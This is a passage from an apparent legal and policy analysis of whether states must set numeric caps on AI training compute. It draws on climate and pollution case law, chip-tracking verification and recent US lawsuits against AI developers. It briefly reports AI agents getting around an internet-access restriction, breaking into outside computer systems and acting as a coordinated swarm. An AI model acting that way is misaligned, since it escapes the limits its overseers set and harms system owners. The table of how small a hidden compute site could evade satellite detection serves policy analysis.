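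This test is less new than it looks. Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, points out that the Court had never used a "but for" test for positive duties and had explicitly rejected it in 2002. The "real prospect" test came from cases without many contributors, such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland*, which was about a teacher who sexually abused a pupil. A claimant in an AI case could therefore use the more lenient test without proving that AI resembles climate change.

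Stoyanova's more damaging criticism is that the Court never returned to the test when it decided that Switzerland was in breach. It did not examine how far any particular measure would have reduced the harm. Nor did it discuss what the measures would cost, although a positive duty may not impose a disproportionate burden. In her view, judges cannot work out what the duty requires of a State unless they connect specific measures with the harm. The Court's approach partly answers this criticism, because it left the choice of measures to Switzerland and so had less need to test each one.

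Her criticism matters a great deal for a compute cap because a cap is a specific measure. A claimant would have to show that the cap had a real prospect of reducing the danger, and the government could reply that its licensing system had just as good a prospect. A judge could use the test to find that the State should have done something, but not to prefer a cap to a licence if both would probably help.

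### The Land of Fires

In January 2025 the Court decided a case that involved a great many sources of pollution but not climate change. It concerned the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area of 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous. Investigators recorded about 980 illegal dumps between 2000 and 2002. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary inquiry that gangs were systematically burying hazardous waste, but the State kept his statement secret until 2013.

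In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), residents complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the authorities had failed to protect their lives from pollution. Italy replied that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness. The Court did not require such proof, because the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the State itself had identified as polluted. Scientific uncertainty did not remove the duty to protect them. That duty included finding out how serious the risk was, since otherwise a State could escape it by not investigating. Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causality. By the same reasoning, a government that had never tested frontier models could not rely on its ignorance of what they can do.

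The Court found a breach of the right to life. It left Italy wide latitude in choosing practical measures, but held that such a serious threat called for a systematic, coordinated and comprehensive response. Italy had no general instrument to deal with the problem until December 2013, about two decades after the authorities learned of the dumping, and clean-up was still slow years later.

The Court then told Italy to produce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform, according to the European Court of Human Rights' own news summary, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025). Italy has two years from April 2025, when the judgment became final, and the strategy must contain clear time-frames. Neither the summary nor the judgment's headnote mentions a maximum amount of waste, a permitted level of contamination or a number of sites to clean.

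The Court therefore does not automatically require a numeric limit when harm comes from many sources. In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italian law already prohibited the dumping, so there was no lawful total to share out, and the State had mainly failed to investigate, coordinate and clean up. By contrast, heating a house with gas is lawful, and governments have to decide how much of it can continue. A budget is useful when people want to keep doing something that is harmful only in large amounts. Seven judges decided *Cannavacciuolo*, so it carries less authority than the Grand Chamber's climate ruling, but the two are easy to reconcile on this point.

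The Swiss association won through the European Court of Human Rights' generous approach to claims by associations, which Stoyanova thought might spread to other harms with complex causes. In the Italian case, the Court instead confined that approach to climate change and refused to let the Italian associations sue on behalf of their members. A group formed to complain about AI would probably need individual members who qualified as victims themselves.

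### How regulators treat pipes and fields

A factory with a discharge pipe is easy to regulate. Under the American Clean Water Act of 1972, it needs a permit, which can limit how many kilograms of a pollutant it releases in a day. The operator samples what comes out of the pipe and reports the results, so the regulator knows whom to fine if the figure is too high.

When pollution comes from many scattered sources, regulators often start by limiting its concentration in the air or water, whoever put it there. This kind of limit is called an **ambient standard**. For example, European Union law limits the yearly average of nitrogen dioxide in outdoor air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre, falling to 20 in 2030. No driver can break that limit alone, and it binds the government, which has to choose measures such as cleaner buses or restrictions on old diesel cars.

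The Clean Water Act connects the two approaches. If a river would still be too dirty after factories and sewage works had met their basic permit limits, the state must calculate a **total maximum daily load**. This is the most of a pollutant that the river can receive in a day while meeting its water quality standard. The state then divides it up:

total daily load = point sources + diffuse sources and natural background + margin of safety

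Suppose a river can take 1,000 kilograms of nitrogen a day. The state keeps 100 as a margin of safety and allows two sewage works 200 each. That leaves 500, of which 100 comes from natural sources, so the farms may contribute 400. If they now contribute 700, they have to cut their total by 300.

The state can write each sewage works' 200 kilograms into its permit, but it has no comparable way to impose the farms' 400 kilograms. Rain washes nitrogen off hundreds of fields, and some of it travels through groundwater and reaches the river years after a farmer spread it. A gauge in the river measures the total, but nobody can tell from it which farm was responsible. A wet spring can also raise the load even when every farmer has been careful. Congress excluded farm stormwater from the permit system, so states rely largely on subsidies and voluntary schemes.

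In 2010 the US federal government set daily pollution limits for the Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast, with 2025 as the deadline for putting the necessary measures in place. Sewage works made their share of the cuts years early, while farm run-off accounts for much of the remaining shortfall.

In areas where nitrate threatens the water, European law generally allows a farm to spread no more than 170 kilograms of nitrogen from manure per hectare each year. The farmer controls this amount, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of animals and the size of the farm. But the limit has much the same weakness as a compute cap, because 170 kilograms on a sandy slope may do far more damage than the same amount on flat clay.

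Regulators can sometimes avoid monitoring scattered sources by setting limits earlier in the supply chain. The United States limited how much lead refineries could put in each gallon of petrol instead of trying to measure lead at millions of exhaust pipes. It later banned leaded petrol for road vehicles.

### A sum or a maximum

All these methods for diffuse pollution assume that the harm depends on a sum. If e is the amount each source emits, what matters to the river or the climate is

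e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

The worst dangers people fear from AI may depend on something else. If a developer loses control of one sufficiently capable system, it makes little difference how many weaker systems exist. Similarly, a person who wants help with a biological weapon will use the most helpful model available, and a hundred models that give useless advice do not add up to one that gives good advice. If x is how dangerous each system is, the harm then depends mainly on

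the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

Suppose a country sets a yearly budget of 10^27 FLOP. Developers could use it for a thousand training runs of 10^24 FLOP or for a single run of 10^27. Both options would comply with the budget, though MIRI would consider only the single large run far too dangerous. A cap on each run would distinguish between the two cases, and so would a licensing authority that examined each project.

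Many governments let companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide, because a sale does not change total emissions. But trading shares of a compute budget could defeat its purpose, because the richest developer could buy everyone else's shares and train the model the budget was supposed to prevent.

Partial compliance may also achieve less with AI than with diffuse pollution. If 90 percent of farmers follow the rules on manure, the river gets most of the benefit. But the most dangerous AI system in the world may be just as dangerous as before if one developer ignores a cap that 999 others obey.

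This weakens one of the best arguments from the climate cases. A country that cuts its emissions always makes the total a little lower than it would have been, so courts can dismiss the objection that one country's part is too small to matter. But a country may achieve nothing by restraining its AI developers if a more advanced developer abroad carries on. The objection is much weaker for the United States, where many of the leading developers are, than for a country whose only developer is two years behind.

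The maximum is still a simplification, because each project may carry its own chance of disaster, and chances accumulate. If n developers each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small and there are not too many developers, this is close to n × p, which is again a sum. But it is a sum of probabilities, and nobody knows how to convert a developer's FLOP into its p. The answer also depends on how many developers there are and what they are doing.

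### Five developers

Imagine that only five companies can train a frontier model, and that each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. Both figures are invented. The combined risk is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent.

A State that stopped one of the five would reduce this to about 3.9 percent, which looks like a real prospect of mitigating the harm. If the danger came only from whichever company was ahead, stopping one of the others would have no effect.

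Either way, the comparison with diffuse pollution fails. The authorities know who the five companies are, can inspect each of them, and can act before training begins. They are roughly in the position of a regulator with five chemical plants, and the suitable rule is a licence for each project with conditions that fit it. One condition might be a compute limit, especially if the regulator doubts that it can judge a larger model. The regulator would set that limit by assessing the project, so the State would not need to work out a national total and divide it among the companies.

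Competition between the five companies complicates this a little. Each may take more risks because it expects the others to, so the danger of one project may depend partly on the rest. Rules that apply to all five would help, but they need not be numeric. Barring each company from training its next model until an outside evaluator has approved its safety case would slow all five equally.

### A thousand developers

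Now suppose that training has become so cheap that a thousand companies and universities can produce a model as capable as today's best. Assume that each is a hundred times safer than each of the five, with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent,

nearly twice as high as before. A regulator that looked at any one developer would see a negligible risk, as it would if it looked at any one farm.

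The comparison therefore holds for the regulator's workload, since no agency could review a thousand safety cases as thoroughly as five, but not for the harm. Any catastrophe would still come from one system, so a compute budget remains the wrong tool. The case for a uniform cap on each project is strongest when there are many projects, because officials can check a number much faster than a safety argument, and because a State may reasonably prefer to forbid some harmless projects when it cannot tell which of a thousand is dangerous.

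That cap is also hard to apply when training takes little compute. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what happens to an international agreement as the compute needed to violate it shrinks. They conclude that inspectors could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, but could no longer find hidden facilities, because a small one looks like any other building. Farm run-off poses a similar difficulty, but with AI a single undetected violator could be enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

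The best answer may be to control the supply, as regulators did with leaded petrol. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips and that one makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced processors. Even with a thousand developers, a State or group of States could treat the chip supply as a small set of point sources and license their sales. Licensing would have to start early, since it would not cover chips that people already own.

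### Millions of agents

The third situation involves AI agents that companies have already released and people use every day. Suppose ten million agents each carry out 100 tasks a day, and one task in a million ends in a harmful mistake, such as deleting a hospital's records or paying a fraudster. That gives

10^7 × 100 ÷ 10^6 = 1,000 harmful mistakes a day.

A tester who watched one agent for a month would see 3,000 tasks and most likely no harmful mistake. If the number of agents doubled, the harm would double too, although no single agent had become more dangerous. Neither a cap on training compute nor a limit on capability would prevent this, because the model could be well below both.

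The comparison with diffuse pollution holds here. The harm depends on the combined effect of many agents, no single agent is decisive, and most of what they do is useful work that people want to continue. The most suitable rule resembles an ambient standard. A government could measure the total damage, such as the money lost to automated fraud or the hours that hospital systems are down, and set itself a target for reducing it. It could then divide the permitted total among the sources, as American states do with the daily load of a water pollutant.

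Dividing it might be easier for AI agents than for farms, because many agents run on a few models in data centres that large companies operate. A motorway carries thousands of cars, yet the Strasbourg Court could deal with complaints about motorway noise because the road was in one place and the State could act there. A provider that runs two million agents is similar. The regulator could require it to report incidents and keep its error rate below a set figure, or limit how many agents it runs until it does. Agents that people run on their own machines, using models anyone can download, would be like the farms.

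The regulator would have to measure incidents, error rates or the number of agents in use, and training compute is a poor guide to any of these. It would also have to watch for agents that stop behaving like separate sources. If they all run on the same model, one flaw can make them fail on the same day. They can also work together, as the swarm that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did. A thousand coordinated agents are closer to one dangerous system than to a thousand small polluters, so a limit on total harm would also need a rule on how many agents one operator may run as a group.

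## Whether numeric targets and caps can be enforced

Enforcing a target requires somebody to take the government to court when it falls behind, whereas enforcing a cap requires officials to find out which developers have exceeded it. Environmental lawsuits give a fair idea of how well targets work. No country has tried to enforce a cap on training compute, so the evidence on caps comes from engineering studies and recent lawsuits against developers.

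### What makes a target binding

The wording of the law can matter more than the number. In 2000 the British Parliament told ministers to adopt a strategy for ensuring that, as far as reasonably practicable, nobody lived in fuel poverty, unable to afford to heat their home. The strategy promised to achieve this for vulnerable households by 2010. When the government fell behind, Friends of the Earth and Help the Aged sued, but in 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled that the law required only a proper effort, so the government could miss its date without breaking the law.

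A claimant also needs **standing**, the right to bring the case. Dutch law lets a foundation sue in the public interest. In France, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, let the coastal town of Grande-Synthe challenge national climate policy because the town was at risk of flooding, but it rejected the mayor's personal claim. An AI catastrophe might threaten everyone about equally, so a claimant would find it much easier to get standing under rules like the Dutch ones.

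A government cannot miss a 2050 target until 2050, so claimants usually challenge the government's plan, arguing that the plan will not reach the target. If they win, the court must still find a remedy that changes what the government does, and courts have had uneven results with this.

### British carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is much stricter than the fuel poverty law. The minister must ensure that the country reaches net zero by 2050 and stays within a carbon budget for each five-year period. The minister must also prepare policies they consider sufficient to meet those budgets.

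In July 2022 the High Court found the government's net-zero strategy unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95 percent of the cuts needed for the budget covering 2033 to 2037. They had not shown the minister how much each policy would contribute or how the government would find the remaining 5 percent, and the government left the 95 percent figure out of the strategy it sent to Parliament. In May 2024 the court found the government's second plan unlawful too, because the minister had assumed that every policy would deliver its full savings although officials knew of serious risks. A third plan followed in October 2025.

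Without a fixed budget, nobody could have shown that the policies fell 5 percent short. But the judges examined only whether the minister had enough information to approve the plan, and left him to decide whether the policies were good enough. The claimants won twice, but each time the court could order little more than another plan. Britain stayed within its first three budgets, which ran to 2022, though the 2008 recession, the decline of coal and the pandemic all helped.

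### Fines and repeated orders

A State can remain in breach of an exact limit for a long time. European law required Britain to meet the 40-microgram limit on nitrogen dioxide by 2010, but 40 of the country's 43 zones exceeded it that year. The breach was easy to prove from monitoring station data, and ClientEarth, an organisation of environmental lawyers, won in the Supreme Court in 2013 and 2015 and in the High Court in 2016 and 2018. The courts ordered better plans. One plan relied on a forecast that new diesel cars would be far cleaner on the road than they were. London first met the limit in 2024, fourteen years after the deadline.

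The Conseil d'État fined the French State over the same kind of pollution. It threatened a penalty of €10 million for every six months of delay and had imposed €40 million in total by the end of 2023. Most of the money went to public bodies that monitor or combat pollution, so it stayed within the public sector.

The same court was more patient in the Grande-Synthe case. In July 2021 it gave the government nine months to adopt measures to meet France's legal target of cutting emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. In May 2023 it found that the measures were still not credible enough and extended the deadline to June 2024, but did not impose a fine. It closed the case in October 2025 after the government took further measures. It judged them against the original 40 percent target, although the European Union had since adopted stricter targets.

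Another French court could be more exact because it had a carbon budget to apply. France had exceeded its budget for 2015 to 2018, and in October 2021 the Paris administrative court calculated that 15 million tonnes of the excess remained after emissions fell during the pandemic. It ordered the State to make up that amount by the end of 2022. The court could hardly have based such an order on a duty to take adequate measures, because there would have been no excess to calculate.

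### The Dutch nitrogen ruling

Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry settles on Dutch heaths, dunes and bogs, where it damages plants that need poor soil. For each kind of habitat, scientists estimate a critical deposition value, the amount of nitrogen that can fall on a hectare each year before the habitat is at risk. Dutch law required the government to bring 40 percent of the sensitive protected area below this value by 2025, 50 percent by 2030 and 74 percent by 2035.

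On 22 January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the State was acting unlawfully. The government was already clearly going to miss the 2025 target and was forecast to miss the next one as well. The court ordered the State to reach 50 percent by the end of 2030 and to prioritize the most vulnerable habitats. If the State fails, it must pay Greenpeace €10 million.

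Greenpeace had an unusually strong case because the law specified both the number and the date, so the judges did not have to derive them from general principles, as the courts did in *Urgenda*. They could also rule almost six years before the 2030 deadline because official forecasts showed what the policies were likely to achieve by then. The €10 million penalty is weak, however. An earlier government had planned to spend about €24 billion on reducing nitrogen and restoring nature, so a government could save far more than the penalty by doing too little. The governing parties had already announced that they wanted to remove the critical deposition value from the law.

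### Bonaire and the supervision of Switzerland

A year later the same Dutch court heard a case in which the State's numeric targets were too weak. The case concerned Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands and has fewer than 30,000 inhabitants. Greenpeace argued that the government was doing too little to protect the islanders from climate change. On 28 January 2026 the court agreed. It found that the State had breached their right to private and family life and the ban on discrimination, because it had prepared the European part of the country much better than the island.

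The Netherlands had a target of cutting emissions by 55 percent by 2030, but the law treated it as an aim, not an obligation. The court gave the State 18 months to put binding reduction targets for the whole economy into national law, with intermediate targets on the way to 2050, and to show how much the country could still emit. The State must also draw up a climate adaptation plan that covers Bonaire and that it can carry out by 2030. Greenpeace had asked for net zero by 2040, but the court let the legislature choose the figures, within what the Netherlands had agreed to at the United Nations.

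This order applies the reasoning of *KlimaSeniorinnen* at the national level, and a similar order about AI is easier to imagine than one that names a figure. The Greenpeace order also creates a risk that the State will comply only in form. If the government enacts a target that Greenpeace considers unfair to the rest of the world, the parties will have to go back to court to argue about the number itself.

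Switzerland has already reached that stage. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, supervises how States carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The government told the Committee in October 2024 that a revised law had filled the gap for 2025 to 2030, and argued that its targets quantified future emissions well enough without a separate carbon budget. The Committee welcomed the new law in March 2025 but asked for more information about how Switzerland had calculated its targets. It reviewed the case again that September and left it open.

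The Committee has few ways to make a State comply. It can keep the case on its agenda, criticise the State in a resolution or, by a two-thirds majority, ask the Court to rule that the State has refused to comply. It has asked for such a ruling only twice, over political prisoners in Azerbaijan and Turkey, and it cannot impose fines. Switzerland has filled the gap for 2025 to 2030, which was the easiest failure to prove. The carbon budget is the disputed part of the judgment, because the government can argue about the words "or otherwise".

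### When the legislature changes the number

A legislature that dislikes a target can also repeal it. Germany's climate law set yearly emissions limits for each sector of the economy. Transport exceeded its limit, and in November 2023 a higher court in Berlin ordered the government to adopt an emergency programme. Parliament amended the law in 2024 so that the government no longer had to adopt such a programme when a single sector exceeded its limit. Scotland's government had missed eight of twelve annual emissions targets by 2024. That year the Scottish parliament abolished the annual targets and a promised 75 percent cut by 2030, and replaced them with five-year budgets.

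Both changes may have been made in good faith. The Scottish target had become almost impossible to meet, and a five-year budget is less sensitive to one cold winter. But they show why claimants want a court to find that human rights law itself requires a numeric target. A parliament can repeal a statutory target by an ordinary vote, but the State would still be bound by a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights. If a compute target were set only in an ordinary statute, the State could abandon it as soon as a developer wanted to train a larger model.

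A breach of a compute target would probably be easier to prove than a breach of a nitrogen target, because the government could add up the training compute of a few large developers instead of modelling thousands of farms. Suppose the government had promised to halve the country's yearly training compute by 2030, and developers' plans for new data centres pointed to a doubling. A court that followed the Dutch nitrogen judgment could intervene well before 2030, though judging by the British cases, the result might only be a better plan from the government.

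### Three ways to lose track of chips

A government that wants actual restraint therefore needs rules for developers and a way to check them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be supervised. Inspectors then have to prevent prohibited uses of supervised chips, make sure that new chips enter supervised facilities, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

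The first job looks achievable at almost any cap. Inspectors could have permanent access to a data centre, watch it with tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to check that the developer described it honestly. If they still had doubts, they could turn the chips off. A lower cap makes this more expensive because it covers more sites, but it does not make each chip harder to watch.

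New chips are also fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. An agreement could require each chip to be tracked from the factory to a supervised site and prohibit transfers anywhere else. As a last resort, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory for frontier chips to remain infeasible for some years, though a very low cap would eventually make simpler chips worth producing in secret.

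Enforcement fails first at finding undeclared chips. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and linked 15.7 million of them to a company. It has located the buildings that hold about 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

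If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for untracked chips only once, when the agreement began. That makes an early agreement easier to enforce than a late one. Yet most of the measures in the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are for supervising known chips, and fewer are for tracking new chips or searching for untracked ones.

### How small a site could break each cap

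Satellites can recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site that draws about 10 megawatts holds roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and is near the lower limit of what they find reliably. At 40 percent of peak speed, the site performs

10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need to reach each of the proposed caps at that rate.

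| H100-class chips | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly enforceable at present, because exceeding it within a year at one site would take about 80,000 chips, and a site that size is difficult to hide. The cap of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. A building that size looks much like other commercial buildings from above. Its electricity use does not stand out either, because between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use at least 1 megawatt, according to estimates that Koopmanschap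 and Barten cite, and many factories have a similarly steady demand for power.

The caps that leave the widest margin of safety are also the hardest to verify. Under Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit for monitoring, the authorities would catch a small violator only if they knew where the chips were. The plan relies heavily on declarations, sales records and informants to locate them.

Better training methods make a compute cap harder to enforce over time. A single site just too small for satellites to detect can perform about 10^26 FLOP in ten months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a regulator would have to lower a 10^27 FLOP cap to 10^26 after about 15 months to keep the same protection, and from then on a hidden site could break it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the cap would reach that level in a little over two years. Newer chips also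 do more work for the same electricity, so a 10-megawatt site will hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The 10-megawatt figure relies mostly on one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better than a program that uses public images. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected. They did not study what governments would do after finding a violation, the stage at which the Iranian limits failed.

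All this matters much more between rival States than within one country. A commercial developer has to hire engineers, pay for electricity, satisfy auditors and sell the model, and any of its employees might report a secret training run. A government that hides a site can silence the employees and owns the records. A national cap on companies like OpenAI or Google could therefore work at levels where a treaty between the United States and China would be hard to verify, though the national cap would not stop a violator abroad.

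### Compute that developers report themselves

Within a country, regulators still need to know how much compute a developer has used, and today they rely on the developer's own report. Ansari rates 20 possible methods of checking or controlling compute by how close they are to working.

The most practical way to check compliance with a compute cap is to use the billing records that cloud companies already keep, which list the chips each customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Regulators could ask for these records now, although they would not cover a developer that owns its data centres. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but the customers in those tests were not trying to disguise their work.

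A meter inside each chip would be much better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and somebody who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter and another four years before enough chips contain one, or five and a half to eight years in total. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of more than 400 in five and a half years. A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP would by then have to be near 2 × 10^24 to give the same protection.

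Ansari argues that a compute meter only needs to show whether someone has tampered with it, even if it cannot prevent tampering. Nuclear inspectors put seals on equipment for this purpose, and inspectors of AI developers could do the same. This standard seems sensible, because a broken seal gives a regulator grounds to investigate even if the regulator cannot tell how much compute the developer used.

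### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over developers' figures. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

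It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, many times the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the chips in a run of 10^26 FLOP. The fines cover false or missing information as well as breaches of the main duties, so a developer that hid its compute would risk a large fine. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

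These powers would need some changes before the Commission could enforce a cap with them. The Commission's guidelines allow a 30 percent tolerance, so a developer whose true total was 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could report slightly less than 10^25 in good faith. This hardly matters for a trigger threshold, since the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have exceeded the limit by 40 percent without breaking the reporting rules, so the law would have to require better measurement or judge developers by the upper end of the estimate.

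The Commission's power also depends on companies wanting access to the European market. It can threaten a company that sells there, but it has no right to inspect a data centre in Texas, and the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a provider places on the European market. A developer that trained a very large model in America and used it only for its own research might never be subject to the fines, so a training cap would have to apply where the chips are located.

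### The lawsuits against developers

In the United States, where most of those chips are, people who want a limit have begun asking courts to impose one. They cannot rely on a constitutional duty to protect, so they sue the companies under state law. In an early attempt in 2023, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to freeze development of OpenAI's products until an independent council could approve their uses. They also asked for safeguards to stop the technology from surpassing human intelligence, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*.

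Florida went further on 28 September 2026, when its attorney general asked a state court in Highlands County to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He had sued the company in June. Three days before the request, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. The company responded to the motion by saying that rules should cover the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (2026) questions whether such an order could apply to development outside Florida, because the motion relies on a law that provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state".

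Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. They mainly allege harm to young users, but Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. They had not yet proved any of the allegations in court. These cases, like Florida's, use consumer protection law, which legislators wrote to deal with misleading sales practices.

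Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI made the broadest request in a suit they filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the four nonprofits want the judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best each had when the groups sued. They also want an order against letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

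### The legal basis in California

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. A claimant can use it to enforce standards from other laws. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the groups invoke the public policies of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is an activity, such as running a smoky factory, that harms the health, safety or property of the community.

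Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. That argument has some support in California case law. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let an association of doctors sue a health insurer on a similar basis, because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy.

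The companies' own warnings are useful evidence that they knew of the danger. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites Anthropic's 10 November filing with the financial regulator, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also describes agents that broke into outside computer systems during 2026. A claim about those intrusions is fairly conventional, because they have already happened. But the intrusions would more naturally support an order to keep agents properly contained during tests than an order to stop building better models. Judges normally fit an injunction to the harm the claimant has proved, so the groups have to connect greater capability with an imminent danger.

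The companies can also point to SB 53, in which California's legislature chose not to limit models' size or ability. Under the state's case law, a company has a complete defence if another statute expressly permits what it did. SB 53 regulates large training runs but does not quite declare them lawful, so this defence may fail. Even then, the judge could decline to act, because California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy. OpenAI has already made a similar argument. A Hawaii resident who sued the company in federal court wrote in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Scientific American) that it wanted the case dismissed because AI regulation was a political question for Congress and the president.

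The San Francisco complaint does not itself bind the companies, which may continue training unless the judge grants an order. Florida's earlier motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Whether a judge could apply the line

The San Francisco groups ask for a capability limit without a number. Each company's limit would be set by its own best system, so the judge would not have to decide how capable is too capable. But a company that was behind its rivals in November 2026 would have to stay behind, even if it only wanted to build something a rival already sold.

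A judge who granted the order would then need a way to compare two systems. Capability is not a single quantity, and a new model might be better at medicine but worse at programming than its predecessor. Test results also depend heavily on the surrounding software, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The groups want to restrict systems and not only models, so OpenAI might break the order without any training if it gave an old model a better way to manage its memory. A developer could also make a model more reliable for safety reasons and find that it completed more tasks.

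This is a serious difficulty. Courts punish people for breaching an injunction, so the order has to state clearly what they may not do. The judge could define the comparison by a fixed set of tests, but the tests would become less useful over time, and developers would have an incentive to score low. Alternatively, the judge could forbid any training run that used more compute than the company's largest so far. Developers could check in advance whether a run complied, but they could also comply and still build a much stronger model by using better methods.

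A total ban on training new general-purpose models would be the easiest version to enforce, but it goes beyond what the groups requested because it would also stop a company from replacing a dangerous model with a safer one of equal ability. A judge might instead appoint an independent expert to review each proposed model and report to the court. That comes close to what Florida wants, and the judge would only have to check whether the third party had approved the model, without measuring anything. The third party would have to make the hard decision about what is safe enough, and Florida's motion would leave the court to decide who that should be and what standard to use.

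Dutch courts have already had to decide whether to set a numeric limit for a single company. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut the carbon dioxide emissions connected with its business by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but found too little scientific agreement to say what percentage applied to a single oil company. A court in San Francisco would have to set AI limits for five groups of companies at once, without anything like the decades of research and the global temperature limit that the Dutch judges had.

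## The argument that the duty requires a numeric limit, premise by premise

In Shell's case the Dutch appeal judges accepted that the company had a duty and still declined to attach a percentage to it. Anyone who thinks the law already requires a cap on AI has to explain why a court should go further there. The best argument has five steps:

1. States must protect people's lives from a foreseeable AI catastrophe.
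2. To do so, they must adopt a legal framework capable of preventing one.
3. No framework is capable of that without a binding numeric limit.
4. Governments can set a number that they can defend.
5. So they must set one.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the whole of it for AI. Druzin and colleagues defend something close to the first step, and the Swiss climate claimants argued something like the third about emissions. The first step is taken as given here because General Comment 36 and the duty to regulate dangerous activities support it reasonably well. The conclusion then follows, provided that "capable" and "limit" keep the same meaning throughout.

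### What "capable" means

Premise 2 is false if a capable framework must guarantee that nobody dies, because the duty to protect life requires only a proper effort. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, a manuscript on how far the Strasbourg Court can go without abandoning its earlier environmental judgments, argues that a State that took appropriate measures and still missed its climate target should not be at fault if the failure is not attributable to it. A government could make a similar argument if a developer deceived its careful licensing office.

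"Capable" might instead mean that the framework has a real prospect of reducing the danger. The case law supports this reading well, but nearly any serious AI law would qualify, so premise 3 would be plainly false.

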